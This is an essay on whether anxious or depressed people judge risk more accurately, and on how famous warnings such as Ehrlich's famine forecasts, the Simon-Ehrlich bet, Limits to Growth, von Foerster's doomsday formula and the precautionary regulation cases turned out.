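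## Are anxious or depressed people better judges of risk?

Depressive realism is a well-known hypothesis in psychology that depressed people judge some matters more accurately than others do, because they lack the comforting illusions that most people have. If this were true of danger, a pessimist's temperament would be evidence for the pessimist's forecast. Ben Recht's remark that AI forecasters belong to a long tradition of anxious people, which sounds like a reason to trust them less, could then be a reason to trust them more. However, the strongest support for the hypothesis comes from experiments with a light bulb rather than judgments of danger.

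### The button and the light

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published the original experiments in 1979. They were testing a theory that depressed people underestimate their influence over the world. In each round, a student could press a button or leave it alone, and a green light then came on or stayed off. Some of the students were mildly depressed, judging by their answers to a questionnaire. At the end, all the students estimated how much they had controlled the light.

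Researchers measure the true degree of control, or contingency, as the difference between two probabilities, as Msetfi, Murphy and Kornbrot (2012) explain in *Dysphoric Mood States are Related to Sensitivity to Temporal Changes in Contingency*:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{light} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{light} \mid \text{no press})$$

If the light comes on in 15 of the 20 rounds when a student presses and in 5 of the 20 when she doesn't, the contingency is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If it comes on in 15 of the 20 either way, the contingency is zero, and she has no control even though the light usually follows her press.

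The two groups differed most when they had no control over the light. When it came on in 25 per cent of rounds, both groups rated their control as low. When it came on in 75 per cent, the depressed students still rated their control near zero, but the others thought they had a moderate amount. The depressed students were also accurate when pressing the button did make a difference, so they were not giving low ratings every time.

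### Why the depressed students did well

Depressed people may do better at this task because they press the button less. If the light comes on in 75 per cent of rounds whether or not she presses, a student who presses in 36 rounds out of 40 will see it follow a press about 27 times, and has only 4 rounds in which to learn what happens when she doesn't press. A student who presses in 12 rounds will see the light follow a press about 9 times and has 28 rounds for comparison, so she has better evidence of whether pressing matters, whether or not she is depressed.

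Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012) tested this explanation in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*. They asked 49 students to make a flash reappear quickly on a screen by pressing the space bar. The computer followed a fixed schedule, so the flash came back quickly in 38 of 50 rounds whatever the students did. On average, the students rated their control at 37 out of 100. Those with more symptoms of depression gave somewhat lower ratings, though the link fell just short of statistical significance, and they pressed much less often. Once the researchers accounted for how often people pressed, depression no longer predicted the ratings. In a second study, with 198 people, the researchers used instructions to change how often people pressed, and mood again made no difference to the ratings.

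Passivity can't explain every result, though. Msetfi and colleagues gave 48 students two buttons. One produced a flash 85 per cent of the time and the other 15 per cent, and the two were swapped halfway through each trial. The students in low spirits pressed, if anything, slightly more often than the others. Their presses also matched the odds slightly more closely, although neither group used the best strategy, which was to press only the better button.

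Another explanation is that depressed people may be more reluctant to say they have control. In *The sad truth about depressive realism*, Allan, Siegel and Hannah (2007) note that non-depressed people overestimate their control when the light comes on often, while depressed people do so little or not at all. They suggest analysing the task like a hearing test, to separate what people can detect from how readily they report it. A patient who seldom reports hearing a tone will raise few false alarms, but may not have better hearing. Similarly, people who are reluctant to claim control will do well whenever they have none.

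The waiting time between rounds matters too. Msetfi, Murphy and colleagues found in *Depressive realism and outcome density bias in contingency judgements* that the effect depended on the length of these gaps and on how common the light was. They concluded that depressed people take less account of the context, not that they judge more accurately. Suppose the light comes on in 15 of 20 rounds with a press and 15 of 20 without. A student who also counts 20 empty gaps as times when she didn't press and saw no light will think it comes on without a press in 15 cases out of 40. By her count the contingency is 0.75 − 0.375, or about 0.38. The experimenter will record an illusion of control, although the student's answer differs from the experimenter's only because she counted the gaps.

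### What larger studies found

The first meta-analysis of this research, published in 2012, combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants. It found a small overall depressive realism effect of 0.07 standard deviations. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a depressed person picked at random would be more realistic than a non-depressed one about 52 per cent of the time. Both groups were optimistic on average, the depressed participants by 0.14 standard deviations and the others by 0.29. The depressive realism effect was 0.15 in studies that had no objective standard to judge the answers against, but only 0.03 in studies that had one.

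A larger analysis has since found a small effect in the opposite direction. Yeung, Lam and Chan (2026), in *Depression and accuracy of judgment*, combined 151 samples totaling 33,043 people and found that depressed people were 0.09 standard deviations less accurate. They did better in judgments of control, in complex analytical tasks and in questions about themselves. They did worse when their depression was severe or when the task was simple, was not about themselves or involved ambiguous social information. For example, people in a low mood were better at telling from videos who was lying but worse at reading other people's emotions, according to Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study*.

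These findings are hard to apply to forecasts of catastrophe. Depressed people should have an advantage in estimating the risk of a pandemic or an AI disaster because the task is complex, but a disadvantage because it is not mainly about themselves. Yeung and colleagues also found that studies that did not mention depressive realism were more likely to show depressed people distorting reality. So researchers' expectations may have influenced which tasks they chose or which results they published.

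In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate the original finding, using an analysis plan they had committed to in advance. They gave 246 online workers and 134 students a version of the light task and a separate test of overconfidence. Symptoms of depression were not associated with greater realism on either. Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* reports that in one of the two samples, people with more symptoms overestimated their control.

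Alloy replied in the same article that this was not a direct replication. Dev's team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the weakest results. They asked people to judge their control throughout the task instead of only at the end, and measured depression in advance, so people's moods could have changed by the day of the test. Her best point is that the non-depressed participants showed no illusion of control this time, so depressed people couldn't stand out by lacking it. Even so, an effect that depends on when the experimenter asks the question is a poor basis for trusting depressed people's judgment in general. Alloy doesn't recommend that either, and called the claim that depressed people perceive the world more accurately "too broad and general a statement".

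### Predictions checked a month later

Forecasts of real events are closer to the subject of catastrophe than judgments about a light. For *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events* (2006), Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis asked 153 people with widely varying levels of depression to estimate the chance of 40 events happening to them in the next 30 days. A month later, the participants reported which events had happened. People with more symptoms had made predictions that were too negative. An Ohio State University study, *Moderators of the Relationship between Cognitive Bias and Depressive Symptoms* (2007), also found a link between depression and biased predictions.

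Strunk and other colleagues recently ran a larger study, which the science writer Eric Dolan (2026) describes in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*. In three monthly surveys, 372 adults with very high or very low levels of depression made predictions about 20 pleasant and 20 unpleasant events. The most depressed people underestimated how likely the pleasant events were, while the least depressed overestimated it. Participants themselves reported what had happened, and depressed people may have forgotten some of the pleasant events. If so, their forecasts were even further from the truth than the study suggests.

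The depressed group was pessimistic mainly about good events. Their predictions of unpleasant events were less accurate than other people's, but not consistently too high or too low. Someone who wrongly expects no invitations or holidays next month may not overestimate the chance of an accident. The study also left out everyone between the two extremes. If the least depressed people are too hopeful and the most depressed too gloomy, some people in the middle may be unbiased, and they could include many who are mildly pessimistic.

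None of these forecasts were about the wider world. A forum review of the research, *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, describes a study in which depressed people made worse predictions about sport than others did. Their predictions were further from the base rates, especially for rare events, so they expected unusual events more often. That habit would lead people to overestimate the risk of catastrophe, but the reviewer suspects the result may apply only to sport.

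Depressed people also respond differently to new information. In *Losing the rose tinted glasses*, Garrett, Sharot and colleagues (2014) gave the belief-updating task to 15 people with clinical depression and 14 without. Thirteen of the 14 healthy participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, compared with 9 of the 15 patients. Both groups' first estimates of their risks averaged about 32 per cent, so the patients did not start out gloomier. Korn and colleagues had found the same difference in updating among patients in hospital.

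Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022) carried out the first independent replication, *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, with larger groups recruited online. They too found that depressed people lacked the usual bias toward good news about unpleasant events, but their results for pleasant events were inconclusive. The two teams also disagree about the cause. Garrett's patients reacted more strongly than other people to bad news and about equally to good news, whereas Hobbs and colleagues think depressed people respond too little to good news. Those are different habits, and the second would keep a pessimist pessimistic. (The objections that Shah's team made to the updating method apply to both studies.)

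### Fear and anger

Anxious people, like depressed people, tend to expect bad events. *Depression, Generalized Anxiety Disorder, and Certainty in Pessimistic Predictions about the Future* (2007) found that, among 65 students, those with more symptoms of either anxiety or depression were more likely to predict that bad things would happen to them. The researchers did not check whether those things happened, so the students may have been right.

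Unpleasant emotions can have opposite effects on how people judge risk. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and avoided risky choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took more risks. In this respect, angry people were more like happy people than fearful ones. In an interview published by Cleveland Scene, Lerner said this is because fear makes people feel uncertain and powerless, whereas anger makes them sure they know who is to blame.

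Lerner and other researchers found the same pattern in November 2001 among 973 Americans judging the risk of terrorism. In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, fear raised people's estimates and anger lowered them, whether people already felt the emotion or the experimenters induced it. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of that gap. If the experiment changed people's feelings but not what they knew about terrorists, at least one of the two emotions made estimates less accurate, though this comparison can't show which.

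*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found that estimates of terrorism risk in the same survey depended on whether people lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, but estimates of ordinary risks such as violent crime did not. This difference was not necessarily an emotional mistake, since people near New York may have had good reason to think they were likelier targets. Their answers also suggest that people can worry about one danger without becoming gloomy about all of them.

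Researchers testing whether anxiety improves judgments of a risk such as infection would have to compare anxious people's estimates with the infection rate among anxious people, not the whole population. Suppose 10 per cent of the population catches flu this winter, and anxious people put their own chance at 15 per cent while calm people put theirs at 8. The calm group looks more accurate. But if anxious people avoid crowds and only 4 per cent of them fall ill, compared with 12 per cent of calm people, the anxious group has overestimated its risk by 11 percentage points and the calm group has underestimated its risk by 4. If anxious people instead take jobs in hospitals and 16 per cent of them fall ill, their estimate was nearly right.

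### What to make of a forecaster's mood

Mood can result from a forecast as well as influence it. A person who studies nuclear strategy or AI may become anxious because they conclude that disaster is likely. In that case, their anxiety is not evidence that the conclusion is wrong. Cheerfulness is not a reason to trust someone's forecast either, since the least depressed people in the study by Strunk and others were too optimistic about pleasant events.

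Temperament can still affect how much we learn from a warning. Suppose a gloomy inspector warns about 80 per cent of the dams that later fail, but also about 60 per cent of the sound ones. A cheerful inspector warns about only 40 per cent of those that fail and 10 per cent of the sound ones. The gloomy inspector is about 1.3 times as likely to warn about a dam that will fail as about a sound one. For the cheerful inspector this figure, called the likelihood ratio, is 4, so a warning from the cheerful inspector should worry us more.

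A pass, unlike a warning, is stronger evidence when it comes from the gloomy inspector. The gloomy inspector passes 40 per cent of sound dams and 20 per cent of those that later fail, so a sound dam is twice as likely to pass. The cheerful inspector passes 90 per cent and 60 per cent, so a sound dam is only 1.5 times as likely to pass. We can calculate these ratios only because we know how each inspector's earlier verdicts turned out. Knowing that one was gloomy and the other cheerful would not be enough.

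## How did the famous warnings of famine and scarcity turn out?

Several of the best-known warnings of the twentieth century included numbers and dates, so we can check them. In *The Population Bomb*, published in May 1968, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. An earlier magazine version placed the famines between 1970 and 1985, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026).

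Famines in the 1970s, the worst of them in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed a few million people by historians' estimates. The world's death rate fell from 13 per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90, according to the Wikipedia entry on *The Population Bomb*. Since the book came out, the world's population has more than doubled and calories per person have risen by 24 per cent.

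In 1968 Ehrlich predicted that deaths from hunger would rise suddenly above their normal level within about a decade. In 2009 he suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. The UN keeps no official count, so nobody can check that figure precisely, but even if it is right, it doesn't show that the forecast was correct. Ehrlich estimated in 1968 that at least 3.5 million people were already starving to death each year. At that rate, about 140 million would have died by 2009 without any new famines. He also cited a magazine's higher estimate, that malnutrition killed five million children a year in India alone.

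His later forecasts were no more optimistic. He once said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. In a 2014 article for Project Syndicate, he and his wife Anne gave humanity a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a collapse driven by starvation.

### What Ehrlich could have known

Ehrlich had reasons for alarm. Around 1958, food production in poor countries had begun to fall behind population. In 1966 the world gained some 70 million people but produced no extra food, so food per person fell by 2 per cent. The United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India that year. The 1967 harvest looked much better, with 5 or 6 per cent more food per person than in 1966, but Ehrlich attributed the recovery largely to good weather.

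He was probably right that the weather helped produce the good harvest, but it also did much to cause the bad years, since the monsoon had failed in India twice running. He treated the drought as part of a trend and the good harvest as luck. Elsewhere in the book he mocks optimists for the opposite mistake, comparing those who celebrate a small drop in birth rates to somebody who sees the temperature rise by two degrees in late December and concludes that spring is coming.

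New varieties of wheat and rice did most to avert the famines, and they were already growing in Indian fields. Plant breeders had made them short and high-yielding, and they responded well to fertiliser and irrigation. Ehrlich knew about them and called them a hopeful sign, but thought it too early to judge their potential. On 8 March 1968, two days before the Washington Post reprinted Ehrlich's article, William Gaud, the head of the American aid agency, named the spread of these varieties the "Green Revolution" in a speech in Washington.

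Experts were far too pessimistic about India's food supply. Ehrlich quoted one, Louis Bean, who thought the grain harvest had peaked at 93 to 95 million tons and gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million for the next two or three years. It reached about 108 million tonnes in 1970–71 and 130 million in 1980–81. Another expert, Raymond Ewell, was wrong only about the timing. He thought India might be able to feed 200 million more people by 1990 or 2000, but could not see how it could do so by 1980. By 1980 India had gained nearly that many people and was feeding them largely from its own harvests.

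A careful observer in 1968 could not have known that the new seeds would work so well. Even Norman Borlaug, who bred the wheat, said on accepting the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 that they had provided only a breathing space. So it was reasonable to fear serious famines, but not to be certain of them. The scale of Ehrlich's prediction should also have made him hesitate. He was predicting something several times worse than the deadliest famine on record, which killed perhaps 15 to 45 million people in China from 1959 to 1961.

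Ehrlich also misjudged births. He correctly explained that people in industrial countries had come to want fewer children, but he expected poor countries to have "the greatest baby boom of all time" because so many of their people were under 15. Those young people did have a great many children in total, but the worldwide average has fallen from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two now.

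The predicted famines could be counted either as a false alarm or as a harm that action prevented. Governments and foundations paid for plant breeding partly because they feared hunger, so a milder warning of famine might deserve some credit. Ehrlich's warning doesn't, because he had said that no crash programme could stop the famines. He was wrong either way, as Morgenthau was about nuclear war.

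Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93 (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, 2026). On 18 November the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, a leading American journal, published a tribute that called him a visionary, and in early December it drew angry replies. Bolt's *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring* (2026) attacked it on a conservative website. Demsas's *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) objected that the tribute spent one paragraph on Ehrlich's most influential book, put "failed predictions" in quotation marks, and left out his support for coercive sterilisation in India. Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) also connects the book with oppressive population policies.

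Demsas credits Ehrlich with making predictions specific enough to be proven wrong. The article's title goes too far, though, because Ehrlich's research on how plants and insects shape each other's evolution founded a field. The cover of *The Population Bomb* described him as "a qualified scientist", and he was one, but his knowledge of butterflies helped him little in forecasting harvests. Late in life he said only that he would give parts of the book "different emphasis", according to the Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*.

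### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would overcome shortages, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Simon let him choose any raw materials. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with advice from two colleagues, and put $200 on each. Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference if the five together cost more in September 1990 than in September 1980, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay Simon if they cost less.

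All five metals in the Simon-Ehrlich bet became cheaper, so Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Tin and tungsten prices fell by more than 60 per cent and copper by about 24 per cent, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly. Hannah Ritchie reviews the result in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025).

The cheque makes it look as if the metals lost 58 per cent of their value, but that doesn't fit the prices of the individual metals. Suppose tin and tungsten each fell by 70 per cent, copper by 24, and the other two by 5. Ehrlich would then have owed

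$$200 \times (0.70 + 0.70 + 0.24 + 0.05 + 0.05) = \$348$$

The most likely explanation is that Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices rose by about 58 per cent over the decade, so $576 in 1990 was worth about $365 in 1980. If that is right, the real price of the metals fell by a little over a third, and Simon still won comfortably.

### Was Simon lucky?

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 periods (61.6 per cent), and the period of the real bet was among his 15 worst. He would also have won 59.5 per cent of the 84 25-year periods. They concluded that Simon had been lucky, and that nobody should use the bet as an argument against conservation.

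These figures are weaker evidence for Ehrlich than they look. The periods overlap, so a single boom in metal prices counts as several wins for him. The century contains only about ten separate decades, and a fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses about 38 per cent of the time. The data also end in 2008, near the top of a boom, and the last ten-year period was the most profitable of all for Ehrlich.

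Kiel and her colleagues also report that Ehrlich would have gained 12.8 per cent on an average ten-year bet. That gain does not by itself show growing scarcity, because an average of percentage changes can be positive even when prices end where they began. If a metal doubles in price in one decade and halves in the next, the average of +100 and −50 per cent is a gain of 25 per cent. The longer bets are more informative. If metals had been rising by 12.8 per cent a decade, a 25-year bet should have gained about 35 per cent, but the average gain was 15 per cent.

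Ritchie scored each metal separately over calendar decades, such as 1900 to 1910, and found that the two men would each have won about half the time. Other economists are similarly divided. *Better lucky than good*, by Ross Emmett and Jason Grabowski (2022), treats the bet as a problem in finance. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy (2020) defended Simon, and generally measure prices by how many hours people must work to afford something. This measure favours Simon because wages have risen faster than other prices. If copper costs the same as in 1900 after inflation but real wages have tripled, a worker can buy a kilogram with a third of the labour. The worker is better off, but the change mostly reflects higher wages and is little evidence of how much copper is left.

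The bet was a poor way to decide who was right, because both men had made claims about the long run, and metal prices over ten years depend heavily on recessions, wars and cartels. To illustrate with invented figures, prices might rise in 75 per cent of decades if resources were running out, and in 45 per cent if they were not. Simon's win would then be 2.2 times (55/25) as likely if he was right as if Ehrlich was. Someone who started out undecided should have become only about 69 per cent confident that Simon was right.

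Prices and output over the whole century are much better evidence than a single decade. Ritchie found that the five metals cost roughly the same as in 1900, with chromium a possible exception, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Research on a wider range of minerals found no overall trend in prices since 1840. If growing demand were exhausting these metals, output probably could not have risen so far without pushing up prices. Simon was therefore probably right about metals, although he was lucky in the decade his bet covered.

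Metal prices do not test Ehrlich's main forecast, which was about food, and Ritchie finds it puzzling that he agreed to bet on metals at all. Metal prices also do not measure damage that nobody pays for, such as the loss of species, which Ehrlich also worried about.

### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Donella and Dennis Meadows published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about the future of industrial society. The team built a computer model, World3, that linked population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. More industry, for example, produced more goods but used up resources and created pollution, which reduced harvests and shortened lives.

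*The Limits to Growth* ran its model from 1900 to 2100 under different assumptions. In the standard run, which assumed no major changes, growth continued into the twenty-first century until resources became so costly to extract that industry collapsed, followed by food production and population. When the initial resources were doubled, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. Adding nuclear power, recycling, pollution controls, higher crop yields and reliable birth control delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The model avoided collapse only when people also deliberately limited the growth of population and industry, and started soon enough.

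Critics often say that the book predicted the world would run out of oil, or gold, before 2000. It didn't, but it contained a table that is easy to read that way. If known reserves would last *s* years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r* each year, they will last

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + rs)}{r}$$

The book calculated that known oil reserves would last 31 years if use stayed constant. With use growing by 3.9 per cent a year, they would last 20 years (*T*), or 50 if reserves were five times as large. The Meadows team wanted to show how quickly growing demand uses up even a large stock. But known reserves include only the oil that companies have already found and can extract at a profit, and companies look for more when they expect to need it. The world has since burned about three times the reserves in the table, and known reserves are larger now than they were then.

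Economists made the same objection to the model as a whole. World3 had no prices, so a copper shortage in the model could not lead anyone to mine poorer ore or switch to aluminium unless the programmers had written in that change.

The book's scenarios have fit later data better than its reputation suggests. Graham Turner reported in 2008 that thirty years of statistics were closest to the standard run. Gaya Herrington (2021) found that more recent data were closest to two other scenarios, one with doubled resources and one with rapid technological progress. Growth stops in both during the coming decades, but only the doubled-resources scenario ends in collapse.

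These comparisons are weak evidence that a collapse is coming. The standard run shows continued growth until the early twenty-first century, as would almost any sensible forecast made in 1972. Scenarios that diverge only after about 2020 predict nearly the same data before then, so those data provide little basis for choosing between them. The fit shows that the team was good at describing growth, but Turner could not have determined in 2008 whether they were right about how it ends.

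### Infinity on a Friday

The most precise of these forecasts came from the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois. In 1960 they predicted in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They calculated the year with a formula, but the day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday (Yakovenko, 2025, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*).

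In ordinary exponential growth, a population grows by the same percentage every year. Von Foerster's team thought that humans do better than that, because people communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population is better at overcoming the dangers of nature. They assumed that the percentage itself rises with the number of people. In its simplest form, with *C* as a constant, this means

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N^2}{C}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N(t) = \frac{C}{t_0 - t}$$

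This curve is a hyperbola. The population doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it doubles between 100 and 50 years before the date $t_0$, again by 25 years before, and so on, with infinitely many doublings before $t_0$ itself. The team fitted a slightly more general version to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

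The formula's typical error was only about 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years of population figures. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula kept working for decades after the paper was published.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
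|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

Researchers disagree about when world population growth departed from the hyperbolic trend. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the change to the 1960s, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence became evident from the late 1970s. But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the forecast in 1994, and Yakovenko's own hyperbola fits the data until 2000.

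Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate population size from growth rate. The formula required growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3.8 per cent in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then slowed, falling below the required rate during the 1970s. By then the population was well above the formula's projection, and the projection took another twenty years or so to catch up. Someone who checked only the total in 1990 would have thought the forecast was doing very well, about fifteen years after its central assumption had failed.

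Alexander (2019), in *1960*, explains why it failed. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, and inventions allowed the world to support more people. In the twentieth century technology kept improving, but people used the extra wealth to live better and had fewer children, so the loop broke. (Alexander adds that AI might restore it, by turning money directly into researchers.)

DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, calls the estimate "dead wrong". With 8.3 billion people alive, it was plainly wrong as a forecast. But von Foerster's team had written that the population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as before, and they didn't believe this was literally possible. They wanted governments to control population by cutting families to a little over two children. Families did shrink to about that size, mostly without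 the government controls they wanted.

Yakovenko has fitted a new curve, in which the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. DeGeurin's figure for 2026 is already higher, though Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly below the UN's. In 2024, the UN's demographers, who work from births and deaths in each country, expected growth to continue until the 2080s.

### What the forecasters held fixed

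All of these forecasters extended a trend without allowing enough for how people would respond to it, but they overlooked different responses. Ehrlich wrote that Calcutta would have 66 million people by 2000 if current trends continued, but added that they could not. He thought deaths would stop them, because he did not expect farmers to grow more food or parents to have fewer children quickly enough. Von Foerster and his colleagues expected food production to keep up. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "will be squeezed to death", which overlooked the possibility that parents would have fewer children. The Meadows team assumed that birth rates would fall as incomes rose, but also that the world had a fixed stock of resources.

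In the cases that went well, the pressure built up over decades, people could see it early, and those who responded usually gained by it. A miner who finds copper during a shortage can get rich, and parents who have two children instead of six can afford to send them to school. Where those conditions are missing, a forecaster has much less reason to expect people to adapt.

Actual famines often had little to do with the trend Ehrlich was watching. The Chinese famine resulted from the government's disastrous farm policies, which officials were afraid to criticise. According to the economist Amartya Sen, Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after, but floods had put labourers out of work and they could not afford rice. Someone who tracked only population against harvests would have predicted famines in the 1970s that never came,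 and would have had no particular reason to expect the one in Bangladesh.

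## How often do warnings prove false, and how often are true ones ignored?

People remember Paul Ehrlich's predictions of famine partly because they didn't come true. A list of such failures can't show how often warnings fail, because it leaves out the warnings that were right. Twenty false alarms would be a poor record if experts had issued only 25 warnings, but not if they had issued 500. A list of true warnings that were ignored, such as the engineers' objections before the Challenger launch, has the opposite problem because it leaves out the false alarms.

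To calculate a rate, researchers must define what counts as a warning and what counts as a harm, and collect every case that fits, before checking how each one turned out. They can then work out the share of warnings that were false alarms and the share of harms that were missed. Both can be high at once, since a forecaster who warns rarely and badly will issue mostly false alarms and still miss most of the harms.

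### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle lets governments act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that it exists. Critics say this leads governments to regulate harmless things, and that complaint prompted the fullest attempt to count false alarms. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, lists all 88 with a verdict on each.

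A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence had given scientists "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
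| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most expensive of the four false alarms was swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because the vaccine seemed to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

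American regulators required warning labels on saccharin from 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, apparently through a mechanism that does not operate in people. They also held back food irradiation after animal studies in the 1960s raised safety concerns, though later reviews found the food safe to eat. In the fourth case, the US Department of Agriculture had extra maize planted in 1971 because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to return. The blight did return, but it was less severe than forecast and did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

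Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. But they collected accusations of false alarm rather than warnings, so their figure of four in 88 does not measure how often warnings prove false. It means that critics of regulation could seldom prove their case by a strict standard, and it depends heavily on how one treats the unsettled and unregulated cases.

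| Way of counting | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases, out of all 88 | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Confirmed cases, out of those judged clearly real or false | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| Unregulated alarms also count as false | 15 of 88 | 17% |
| Unregulated and unsettled alarms both count as false | 47 of 88 | 53% |

Leaving out alarms that led to no regulation makes sense for judging regulators, but not for judging warnings. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was as false as any on the list, and it is left out only because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. But the alarms left out also include a true one, about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave many women serious infections. The 32 unsettled cases are also a mixture of true and false alarms, and some will stay unsettled however safe they are, because scientists find it very hard to show that something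 is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer in humans. The true share of false alarms on this list is probably well above 5 per cent and below 53.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also argued that Hansen and colleagues had labeled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. For example, he said they had treated the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real, and had read ambiguous statistical associations as causal. A method like this can classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

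This objection has some force. The list classes monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as safe. Other entries are much better supported. For example, acid rain damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, as a government research programme reported in 1996. If Cox were right about half of the 28, four (22 per cent) of the remaining 18 clear cases would be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

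### Warnings that nobody chose for being wrong

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample, 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971 that Edward Lawless had described in a 1977 book. Looking back a generation later, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42 per cent) mistaken, according to the *Resources* review *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Even if the 31 cases had been a random sample, the true rate of false warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 59 per cent. They were not random, because Lawless collected warnings that had caused a public row and so left out those that everyone accepted or nobody noticed.

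Mazur's verdicts also conflict with those of Hansen and Tickner. They cite him as the source for seven of the alleged false alarms on their list, but classify none of the seven as false. They call two of them, mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, real risks. Researchers with decades of hindsight can evidently still disagree about whether a warning was true.

Mazur looked for early signs that would distinguish true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government agent or a campaign group. They were also more often true when they did not appear amid other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference. There were exceptions, including Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, which she wrote outside any research institution, for a public that remembered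 other recent scares. Mazur found these patterns in the same 31 cases, so somebody would have to test them on other cases before relying on them.

### Warnings that people ignored

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a first volume of case studies of harms that followed ignored warnings. One covered asbestos. A British factory inspector described the damage from its dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999, and past exposure still kills thousands of people there each year. The second volume added leaded petrol. American health experts warned in 1925 that it would slowly poison the public, and the last country to sell it to motorists stopped in 2021.

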